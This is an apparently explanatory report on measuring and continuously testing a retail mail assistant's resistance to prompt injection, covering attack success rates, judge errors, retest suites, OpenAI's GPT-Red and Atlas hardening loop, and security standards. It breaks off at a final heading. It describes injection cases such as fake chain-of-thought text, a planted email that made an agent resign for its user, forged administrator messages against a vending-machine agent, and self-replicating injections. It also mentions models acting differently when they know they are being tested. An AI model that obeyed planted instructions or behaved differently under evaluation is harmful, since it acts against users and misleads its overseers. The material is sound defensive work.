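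Suppose one in every million emails an attacking program could write would always get a refund. A random sample of 250 has a 0.025% chance of including one. But an attacker who sees which attempts come closest can work towards such an email step by step, then reuse it. The chance of success then jumps from almost zero to almost one, much like the sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' tests.

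When an attacker keeps searching for an attack that works, the result of the whole campaign is more useful, including the number of attempts before the first success. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports these numbers from a contest in which teams attacked an email assistant much like the retailer's. Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before succeeding against text classifiers, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker, and 506 against a model judge.

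For the judge, the number of submissions varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 948, so some teams needed far fewer than the average of 506. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, which makes the defences look weaker than they were. Testers should report the median and the number of failed campaigns.

A few campaigns can't prove much, however long they are. If ten independent attackers all give up, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of similarly skilled attackers who would get through.

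A test can also affect its own result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much such recognition changes Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

### Successes that never happened

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 10 truly succeed. Their judge correctly flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, which adds about 20. The report then lists about 30 successes, two-thirds of them false. If the retailer fixes the flaw completely, the same judge will still produce an attack success rate of about 2%.

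Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

The judge's errors can make equally secure systems look different. In one example, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each system correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. For the first system, the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones. For the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. Testers therefore need the judge's error rates for each system they compare, not just its overall accuracy.

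Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly marks a random 2% of failed attempts as successes, a task on which every attempt fails has a 64% chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in one of its comparisons, where a jailbreak method that relies on many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's mistakes.

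In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%).

In the example with 1,000 attempts, a person can check the 30 reported successes in about an hour. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked all its successful attacks by hand. Missed successes are harder to find. If a person reads a random 250 of the 970 reported failures and finds no mistakes, the rest could still include about ten real successes, as many as the judge found.

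### Program code or a model as judge

A check written in code can define success poorly. Deep and colleagues' scoring program, for example, ignored encoded passwords. But such a check makes the same mistake every time, so developers can correct the rule and rerun it on the stored results.

Model judges make less predictable mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers to harmful requests. Three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful.

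The general models were also easy to mislead. When Gao added a sentence refusing the request before a harmful answer, these models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed almost none. The mail assistant might apologise for being unable to share a customer's address and then share it. Code that compares addresses would catch this, but a judge might not. Gao tested only small open models, so a frontier model may do better.

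*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges perform about as well as chance. This understates how well judges perform in general, because the test included only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But these flagged answers determine a reported success rate. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

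Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both suggest correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of the answers it flags as harmful that really are. This works only if the precision was measured on data similar to the test data. Gao's classifier had a precision of 83.5% on a set in which about 45% of answers were harmful. With the same error rates on a test where 1% of attacks succeed, its precision would be about 6%. A retailer has to measure the judge's errors on its own assistant's replies, including many replies to failed attacks.

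### Secure because it does nothing

A mail assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also have to measure how much ordinary work an assistant completes and how many legitimate requests it blocks, using the same version and settings as in the attack test.

Anthropic's tests of its coding assistant show that a single number can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0%. But Sonnet 5 completed 91.6% of the harmless or ambiguous requests, while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. A buyer who saw only the refusal rates would choose Sonnet 5, even though it failed far more legitimate users.

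An attack can also fail because the agent is not competent enough to carry it out. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded at similar rates, between 9% and 13%, on a bug-fixing task and a security task. The agents' success rate at the work itself was about 12% on the bug-fixing task and at least 59% on the security task, so some attacks on the bug-fixing task may have failed only because of the agents' limited ability. *SkillSafetyBench* therefore also reports attack success for only the cases in which the agent completed its ordinary task. This rate is more informative but is based on fewer cases.

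Reports also have to explain how they count refusals. When *BrowseSafe++* used Claude Fable 5.1 to look for injections in web pages, the model refused to assess between 25% and 30% of the pages. Its false-alarm rate on the HTML pages it did assess was 6.5%, but counting each refusal as an alarm raised the rate to 23.6%.

A small gain in security can cost the retailer more than it saves. Suppose it receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them hostile. A stricter prompt cuts the share of hostile emails that succeed from 2% to 1%, but it also cuts the share of legitimate emails that the assistant handles correctly from 95% to 90%. The prompt prevents one successful attack every ten days and leaves about 500 more customers a day without a proper answer. If a successful attack costs at most 50 euros, the stricter prompt is not worth using, though it could be for an assistant that can disclose medical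 records.

The false-alarm rate, the share of honest emails that the filter blocks, is easier to estimate than the risk of attack, because honest customers don't adapt to the filter. If the retailer tests 300 honest emails, chosen at random from last month's mail, and the filter blocks none, the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below 1%. The estimate stays useful until customers start writing about different things, for example after the retailer adds a new product line.

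### What a report must state

The following table lists what a buyer or auditor needs, with an invented example for the mail assistant.

| The report must state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and settings on the day of the test |
| Goal | The payment service refunds an item above 20 euros although the customer sent no photo |
| Tasks | 40 invented claims, based on a random selection of last month's complaints |
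| Attacker | Two testers with an attacking program; they knew the system prompt and saw the assistant's replies, but not its logs |
| Attempts | 50 per claim, 2,000 in total, with the text revised after each failure |
| Success rates | 20 of 2,000 attempts (1%); 3 of 40 claims within 50 attempts (7.5%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the share of claims that these attackers could break: 2% to 20% |
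| Judge | Program code that reads the payment records; a person checked all 20 successes |
| Comparison | No refund in 400 emails without an injection; 9 of 40 claims broken without the filter |
| Ordinary work | 364 of 400 honest emails handled correctly with the filter, 372 without it; the filter wrongly blocked 6 |
| Gaps and interests | No attacks through images or attachments; the filter's supplier paid for the test |
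| Records | A log of every attempt, reply and verdict, available to the auditor |

The log is especially important because an auditor can use it to calculate rates that the report leaves out, or to apply a better judge to the stored replies. Chouldechova and colleagues note that without such detailed records, a flawed comparison usually cannot be corrected afterwards. They had to run new experiments because the existing data lacked this detail.

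## Turning single tests into continuous testing

Suppose the retailer had the mail assistant tested in October. By December, the supplier has updated the model, and a developer has added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to be generous about late Christmas parcels. The application now appends manufacturers' product descriptions to some emails, which gives outsiders another place to hide an injection. The assistant also has a new tool for changing delivery addresses. Any of these changes could undo a defence that worked in October.

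New attacks can emerge even when an assistant hasn't changed. While training GPT-Red, a model that attacks the company's own products, OpenAI discovered that text imitating a target model's private reasoning could make the target carry out an attacker's command. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that these "fake chain-of-thought" attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. A company that had tested GPT-5.1 thoroughly before this discovery could have received an excellent report and still had almost no protection against them. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models improve, results from a fixed set of attacks increasingly reflect how outdated the attacks are.

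### When to test again

The retailer therefore ties its tests to events.

| Event | What the retailer tests |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | All past findings, a few hundred honest emails, and new adaptive attacks |
| Developers change the system prompt, a filter or a setting | All past findings and the honest emails |
| The assistant starts to read a new kind of text, such as product descriptions | Injections planted in that text |
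| The assistant gets a new tool or a higher limit | The tool's own checks, then attacks by a person who tries to misuse it |
| A new type of attack appears in research or in the logs | Several versions of the attack, rewritten for the mail assistant |
| A month passes without any of these | All past findings and new adaptive attacks |

The monthly run is meant to catch changes the retailer wasn't told about. Some suppliers let customers stay on a date-stamped version of a model for a while, so the retailer can finish testing the new version before switching.

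### Rerunning past findings

Testers add every attack that has ever worked to a retest suite. For each one, they store the email, the invented customer and order it needs, and, where possible, a check written in code. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* describes an OWASP project for this kind of work, in which organisations define their own scenarios and test whether an agent fails against known threats.

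Each attack has to run several times. NCC Group's *non deterministic nature of prompt injection* recommends repeating the same text, or slight variations on it, and then verifying any success. According to SecurityBrief UK, a contest run by the security company Pangea showed that identical text could fail 99 times and work on the hundredth attempt. An attack that works one time in five has an 80% chance of being missed in one rerun, but only about a 1% chance in 20. The retailer runs each of its 40 findings 20 times, which makes 800 emails.

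It also needs a release threshold, the result that a new version must reach before it goes live. Program code should make some failures impossible, such as a refund without an attached image. A single such failure in 800 emails blocks the release, because it means the code is broken. Other failures depend on the model, which occasionally breaks a rule even when nobody is attacking it, so a threshold of zero would block nearly every version. The retailer therefore sets a maximum rate for each of these findings and compares the new version with the current one.

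Suppose an attack that plants a false note about a customer works in 3 of 20 attempts on the current version and in 9 of 20 on the version with the new Christmas sentence. The gap could be chance, so the testers run the attack another 100 times on each version. If the gap persists, the developers reword or remove the sentence. They also check how both versions handle 300 honest emails.

### Searching for new attacks

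The suite contains only attacks that somebody has already found, so once a month, and before any large change, the retailer also runs an attacking model against a copy of the assistant. Longer searches succeed much more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. In the same experiments, access to a database of strategies helped weaker attacking models more than strong ones, so a retailer that keeps a good record of past attacks may only need a cheap attacking model.

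That record can include attacks on different kinds of applications. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examines 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with UC Berkeley. One attack got a false executive approval past an expense assistant, and another used the same ploy to multiply an industrial order by 50. The retailer's testers could try this ploy with a fake note from head office approving a refund.

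Automated searches give erratic results. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) covers 28 runs of an attacking program against GPT-4o-mini, in which changing only the random starting point could change the outcome eightfold. If the retailer's search finds two working attacks in November and ten in December, the assistant may be no weaker. The testers should run several searches from different starting points in each round of testing and compare the averages between rounds.

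Automated red-teaming is worth running when it finds a technique that the suite lacks or shows that one version is weaker than another. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, argues that it has no value to a company except in specific uses, because it finds thousands of working attacks on any current model. Schulhoff is right that the retailer learns little from a large total, but not every model is still that vulnerable. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker broke only 6 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5.

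### Watching the live assistant

Real attackers will try things that the testers didn't think of. David C recommends working out in advance what normal operation looks like, and logging enough to notice anything else. The logs may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, since failed calls can be the first sign of an attack.

Honest customers also cause failed calls, for instance by mistyping an order number, so an alarm should go off only when one email leads to several failed lookups. The retailer can also set alarms for refunds that the payment service rejects and for replies that the output filter holds back. The logs will contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed time.

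If an alarm proves real, staff can require an employee's approval for every refund until they understand the attack. The testers then reproduce it on the copy, try variations, and add the ones that work to the suite.

Monitoring does little against an attacker who has practised elsewhere. OpenAI demonstrated this with a vending machine in its office, which an AI agent manages by chatting with customers. The attacker, GPT-Red, first tested its messages on a simulation. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

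### Owners and deadlines

A finding tends to stay open when nobody is responsible for fixing it. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks, then took only half an hour to remove the vulnerable job.

The retailer assigns each finding to one person based on its cause. A missing check in the payment service goes to the developer who maintains that service, and an ambiguous rule in the system prompt goes to whoever wrote it. The deadline depends on the possible loss. If an attack exposes customers' addresses, the retailer might switch off the lookup the same day and allow a week for a proper repair, while the fix for an attack that produces rude replies could wait a month. If the owner misses the deadline, a manager must either accept the risk in writing or switch the function off.

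Someone other than the owner retests the repair. The attack then stays in the test suite, even if it no longer works, because a later change may bring the weakness back.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI runs a loop of this kind for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The loop has five steps:

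1. The attacking model writes an injection, for example in an email to the user.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that email and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
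5. OpenAI's staff use the same records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's input, and other safeguards around the model.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacking model planted an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI also imitates techniques it sees in real attacks and feeds them into the loop.

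The record of the agent's reasoning should give OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found in experiments that attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI sent the retrained agent to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates from before and after the update, and wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

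*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, that was trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. In a replica of an earlier contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the same kind of exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model worked, and fake chain-of-thought attacks now succeed less than 10% of the time.

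OpenAI measured these results itself, mostly with the attacker used in training. To make the test harder, Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks and whole types of task out of the training. GPT-5.6's robustness on these ranged from just over 50% to 89%. PromptArmor's own attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3% of the time. The retraining clearly helped, but it helped most against attacks like those in the training. GPT-Red had also had less training on conversations with several messages.

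### What a deployer can do instead

A company that rents its model can find the same weaknesses as the maker but has to respond differently. OpenAI disclosed in September that, in simulations, GPT-Red's prompt injections made agents copy the injections into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI is responding by training future models to resist such injections. Outside commentators advise companies to limit which agents have tools with write access and what those tools may send out.

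The mail assistant could spread such an injection by copying it into its replies. If the retailer uses prewritten replies, the assistant can't do this, whichever model the retailer rents. In the vending machine test, GPT-Red forged data so that its message seemed to come from a trusted administrator. The agent's operator could apply a similar remedy by having program code take the sender's identity from the login system.

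The retailer should first fix whatever findings it can by changing permissions or code, because those fixes also hold against reworded attacks. The next option is changing the model. This can bring a large improvement, as the results for fake chain-of-thought attacks show, but it requires rerunning every test. Adding a sentence to the system prompt is the quickest response and the least dependable. A retailer that trains its own input filter can also retrain the filter, as HASTE does. The retailer should also report the attack to the supplier, although it has no say in when the supplier retrains the model.

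### More attacks, weaker defence

A retailer that runs an open model on its own machines could retrain it on successful attacks, but a November 2026 study casts doubt on the value of collecting as many as possible. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

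Both tools train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. *PISmith* (2026) describes the newer tool as better at learning when almost every attempt fails. The researchers used each tool to attack the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. They tested both copies with three attacks that were not used in training.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
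|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. A tool tends to reuse a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both tools check for variety, but they do so by comparing wording, and RL-Hammer passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

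The evidence is only suggestive. With only 40 test tasks, two equally vulnerable models would show a gap this wide by chance roughly one time in ten. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so the rates are far higher than a retailer should expect. However, the same pattern appeared in three of their four comparisons.

Repetition may not fully explain the difference either. Going by the percentages, PISmith broke 385 practice tasks and RL-Hammer 187, which works out to about 19 and 23 collected attacks per broken task, respectively. By the researchers' measure, further attacks in both collections soon added little that was new. Something else about PISmith's attacks may have made them less useful for training.

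Other work also suggests that variety in training helps. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacking model trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so they used many defenders. For jailbreaks, Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which training on a wider range of techniques made models more robust to unfamiliar attacks. This is more direct evidence because the study changed only the variety of training examples, not the number.

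The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique. The attacking model gets an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a technique it hasn't found before. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. This is meant to prevent a common side effect of such training, in which agents learn to abandon the user's task whenever a document looks suspicious.

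On AgentDojo, standard attacks worked on PIPETTE's agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts hijacked up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. That is a difference of only three tasks, but it shows that retraining didn't make the agent overcautious.

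PIPETTE may suit the mail assistant less well because, like CaMeL, it relies on the request being trustworthy. If a fraudster asks for a refund, issuing one is consistent with the request.

### Counting techniques

The study still matters to a retailer that never retrains a model, because suppliers advertise how many attacks their products have withstood. Ten thousand attacks that all rely on claiming the task is complete test only one technique. The retailer should ask suppliers how many techniques their attacks cover, and sort its own test suite by technique.

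Finding many attack techniques may mean accepting a lower success rate. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that earlier automated methods usually produced varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. Damianakis and Psounis measured this trade-off on the open model Qwen3.6-35B by giving their attacker, AutoPI, two strategies and up to 529 attempts per scenario. AutoPI broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 of the 34 techniques in its catalogue when it started from a text known to work and kept improving it, compared with 42.9% with 31 techniques when it tried every technique in turn.

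A fraudster would choose the first strategy, but the retailer needs both. Damianakis and Psounis suggest improving a strong text until further changes yield little, then trying the rest of the catalogue.

### Overfitting to the suite

Developers can also make their retest suite less useful by fitting the system prompt to it. If they reword the prompt until all 40 past attacks fail, they may have adapted it to those particular emails, and a new email with the same trick can get through even though every test passes. Model makers have the same problem on a larger scale. Wallace and colleagues write that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

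Rerunning old attacks unchanged makes a defence look stronger than it is. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed each one once after adding a defence. Across the three defences they tried, between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They treat these rates as a lower bound because their attacker had no chance to adapt to the defences.

One remedy is to keep part of the suite secret. The retailer's developers might see 30 of the 40 findings, while the testers withhold the other ten, chosen to include techniques missing from the 30. If a new version blocks 98% of attempts on the known findings but only 75% on the secret ones, the developers have probably been fitting the prompt to the ones they can see. Once a developer has read a secret finding to fix it, the testers have to replace it.

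The testers can also have a model write new emails for each technique before every run. They should keep the original emails too, since results from different months are comparable only if part of the test stays the same.

### What it costs

If the retailer pays two cents to process one email, a full run of 800 attacks and 300 honest emails costs 22 euros. A search with 529 attempts at each of ten goals costs about 106 euros, plus the fees for the attacking model. The retailer cannot afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red, for which OpenAI used about as much computing power as for some of its largest post-training runs.

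Tools need not cost much either. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) recommends promptfoo for tests that run automatically on each new version of an application. Promptfoo's open-source edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month, or about 12 runs of the suite if each attack email counts as one probe. OpenAI now owns promptfoo, which a retailer should bear in mind when using it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's. Of the commercial platforms for continuous testing in the comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which run up to $1,499 a month.

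Most of the cost is staff time spent reading results, investigating alarms and fixing the problems the tests find. One day a week at 400 euros a day comes to about 20,000 euros a year. That is easy to justify for a retailer that could lose 3,000 euros a day in automatic refunds. A small shop with 20 refunds a month would do better to remove the assistant's refund tool and have an employee approve each refund. The approvals would take about an hour a month, and the shop would have much less to test.

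## Whether prompt hardening can become a standard discipline

A retailer that hardens its prompts and tests them every month can't easily prove that it does this well. Suppose a hotel chain wants to license the retailer's mail assistant for its own guests and asks whether the assistant is secure. The chain would have to make up most of its questions about the system prompt, whereas both companies would know which documents to exchange if it asked about the retailer's web servers.

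### Two practices that are already standard

A security practice is standard when outsiders can judge whether an organisation follows it and have a reason to do so. This takes shared methods, a baseline that auditors can check against, comparable measurements, qualified people, and buyers, insurers or laws that require the work.

Server configuration baselines come close to meeting all of these criteria. A baseline is a published list of recommended settings. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, publishes baselines for Linux servers that include blocking remote logins to the "root" account, which has full control of the server. A program can check hundreds of such settings in minutes, and a setting works the same way on every server that runs the same software.

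Penetration tests vary more because the testers choose what to try, but laws and contracts have made them routine. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires organisations to test their card-data systems at least once a year and after significant changes, and to retest any repairs. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, requires selected institutions to commission a more demanding "threat-led" test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate likely attackers and target live systems.

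| Criterion | Server configuration baselines | Recurring penetration tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Published settings for each product and version | Common phases and catalogues of attacks, with the details left to the testers |
| Checkable baseline | A program compares the server with the list | An auditor can check the date, scope and retest, but not how inventive the testers were |
| Comparable measurements | Share of settings that match the list | Severity ratings, though the findings depend on who tests |
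| Qualified people | Ordinary administrators | Testers with practical exams, often from accredited firms |
| Demand | Audits and buyers' questionnaires | PCI DSS, DORA and buyers |

Penetration testing became standard even though two good testers can spend a week on the same website and return different lists of flaws. Buyers accept this because a competent test is much better than none. AI red-teaming therefore doesn't need a perfect measure to become routine either. Prompt hardening is more like server configuration, since both require someone to get a text right in advance, but it compares badly with server configuration as a candidate for a standard discipline.

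### What an auditor could check in a system prompt

Prompt hardening has shared methods, including spotlighting, random tags and removing secrets, which developers can learn from research papers or from tools such as Prompt Hardener. OWASP also recommends isolating and labelling untrusted content, according to SC Media. But nobody can tell from reading a prompt how well it will resist an attack, which makes it hard to turn these methods into a baseline.

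OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, the most detailed checklist for AI applications, shows how difficult it is to standardise prompt hardening. Now in version 1.0, it has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, level 2 for those that serve customers or process personal data, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar cases. The mail assistant would have to meet level 2.

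OWASP's *Preface* to the standard limits it to requirements that an auditor can verify objectively, and excludes aspirational guidance. For example, the standard requires an agent's login credentials to change on a defined schedule, which an auditor can confirm by comparing the schedule with the logs. An instruction to write a firm and unambiguous system prompt would not qualify.

The 12 chapters of the AISVS cover input validation, access control, monitoring and similar subjects, but none is devoted to system prompts. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists the requirements in the chapter on agents, including limits on how much an agent may do in one run, human approval for high-impact actions, isolated tools and a way to switch the agent off. Most of these controls work outside the model, where an auditor can inspect them.

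The European standards organisation ETSI treats the system prompt mainly as something to document. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers to keep an audit trail that includes their system's prompts, and recommends that they log every change to a system prompt. An auditor can easily check both measures, but neither makes a prompt harder to defeat.

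Another ETSI provision requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". It doesn't specify an attacker, a number of attempts or an acceptable success rate, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant.

A requirement can also be easy to check but achieve little. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires applications to validate untrusted input before it reaches a model, and to block or clean any input in which they detect an attack. An application could probably meet this requirement with a pattern list like Shire and Kim's, which missed nearly every attack in their main test.

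A modest baseline for system prompts is still possible. The table lists six questions an auditor might ask.

| Question | How an auditor could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the prompt contain passwords or access keys? | Search the text |
| Does outside text arrive in a user or tool message? | Read a request that the application sends to the model |
| Does the random tag change with every request? | Compare several requests |
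| Does every change to the prompt have an author, a date and a test result? | Compare the log with the prompt in use |
| Are the rules on what a sender may ask for detailed enough? | Use judgement |
| Does the wording lower the attack success rate? | Test it on the model in use |

The first four questions have clear answers, and a developer could learn in a day to write prompts that pass them. The mail assistant's original prompt, which contained the database password and the customer's email, would have failed the first two. But a prompt can pass all four and still give little protection. Answering the last question requires testing the prompt, so a serious baseline for hardening has to include red-teaming.

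### Tests are easier to standardise

AI red-teaming meets more of the criteria. Its methods are converging, since the eight phases in OWASP's manual give testers from different firms a common sequence. These phases are also similar enough to those of a penetration test that existing firms can adopt them.

ETSI also sets a baseline, at least for whether testing takes place. It treats the retailer as both a "developer", because it built the assistant, and a "system operator", because it runs it. ETSI requires the retailer to test the assistant as a developer before releasing it to users, and as an operator before deploying it. The retailer is also required to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use and to reconsider the risks whenever it changes a setting. ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills.

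The hotel chain could check most of this from documents, much as a payment-card auditor checks the date and scope of a penetration test. Unlike PCI DSS, ETSI's principle on testing sets no fixed interval. That may suit AI applications, which can change several times in a month and then stay the same for half a year, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant company to postpone a test.

Measurement is still the weakest part of prompt hardening. Results from different AI red teams are no more comparable than those from different penetration testers, and they are easier to misread because they are often given as percentages. A buyer who reads "12 flaws found" knows that another tester might have found 15, but may take a "2% attack success rate" as a property of the product. If all testers reported the conditions under which they measured their rates, buyers could at least tell when two results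 are not comparable.

### Testing AI and testing with AI

An organisation looking for a qualified AI red team can easily hire the wrong one, because "AI penetration testing" can mean either attacking AI systems or using AI to attack systems of any kind. A firm can be excellent at one and have no experience of the other.

The best-known new accreditation covers testers' use of AI. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes an optional module that CREST, an industry body that accredits security firms, added to its penetration testing standard in July 2026. An independent assessor examines whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own business and in its services to clients. A firm could pass without ever having tested a customer-service assistant, and a team that attacks language models by hand would not need the module.

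Ten firms had the accreditation by early September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026). Its main strength is that CREST can act against an accredited firm through its existing complaints and discipline process, which it couldn't do if the firm had only made a voluntary promise. An accreditation for testing AI systems could use the same process but would need different criteria, such as whether the firm repeats attacks often enough and checks its judge model for errors.

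NIST keeps the two activities apart in its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its widely used cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Farmer and Abutouq report in *Cybersecurity Insight* that the draft advises organisations to include attacks such as adversarial inputs in their risk assessments, and that organisations may consider AI-assisted penetration tests to keep up with faster attackers. The retailer may want both, but only the risk assessment would lead anyone to examine its system prompt.

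Before hiring a firm, the retailer can ask for an anonymised finding from an earlier test of an AI application. If the finding includes the model version, the number of attempts and the success rate without the injection, the firm has probably done this kind of work before.

### Qualified people

The developers who wrote the mail assistant can learn prompt hardening, provided that someone tests the result, so it doesn't require a new profession. Red-teaming does need specialists, and few people are equally good at attacking language models and web applications.

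Training has begun to appear. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, describes an eight-hour course, offered from October 2026, with practical exercises on prompt injection, jailbreaks and weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. The course also covers using AI in security work, such as analysing unfamiliar software. A web tester could learn the main types of attack in that time, but would be unlikely to gain enough experience to lead a test.

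ISC2 is preparing a certification for AI security. The non-profit already runs CISSP, one of the best-known security certifications. Poireault (2026), in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, reports that ISC2 planned a pilot exam with 3,000 volunteers in December 2026. If the pilot succeeds, the certification will be available in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January. It didn't yet have a name in October.

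The exam will cover six domains:

- AI concepts and security fundamentals
- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
- secure architecture, engineering, and identity and access management
- secure operations and incident response
- threats, testing and lifecycle management

Candidates need four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI-related fields, including two years in cybersecurity and one year in at least two of the exam's domains. An active CISSP or one of several other ISC2 credentials can replace the entire requirement, so someone with a CISSP but no professional AI experience could take the exam.

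This makes sense for a broad qualification, and the retailer could reasonably prefer a certified candidate to decide which tests to commission and which risks to accept. The certification will be weaker evidence that someone can break into an AI application, because testing is only part of one domain. Some established certificates for penetration testers, such as OSCP, require candidates to break into a set of machines within a time limit. An equivalent for AI red-teaming would have candidates attack an agent they haven't seen before and report success rates that an examiner can reproduce.

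### How widespread testing is

In CREST's March 2026 report on AI and penetration testing, 76% of security providers had increased their use of AI over the past year, and 69% were using it in their daily services. These percentages describe the testers' own tools. Readers can easily mistake such surveys for measures of how many organisations test their AI applications.

The same is true of a later CREST study of providers that carry out threat-led penetration tests, mostly for finance. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of the 26 providers used AI beyond experiments. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests on its own. Even if CREST had chosen the 26 providers at random, the 81% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. None of these figures measures how many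 banks, shops or hospitals have had their own AI applications attacked in a test.

Other figures measure interest in prompt hardening rather than how many organisations practise it. People downloaded OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and OWASP's generative AI project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. But downloading a list takes little effort, and many of these people probably work for companies that sell security products.

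A survey that only asked organisations whether they red-team their AI would probably overstate how common the practice is, because a company that had run a free scanner once could truthfully say yes. It would be better to ask what share of an organisation's AI applications an independent tester had attacked in the past year, whether the tests included the tools those applications can use, and whether anyone repeated the tests after the last change of model.

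### What the law requires

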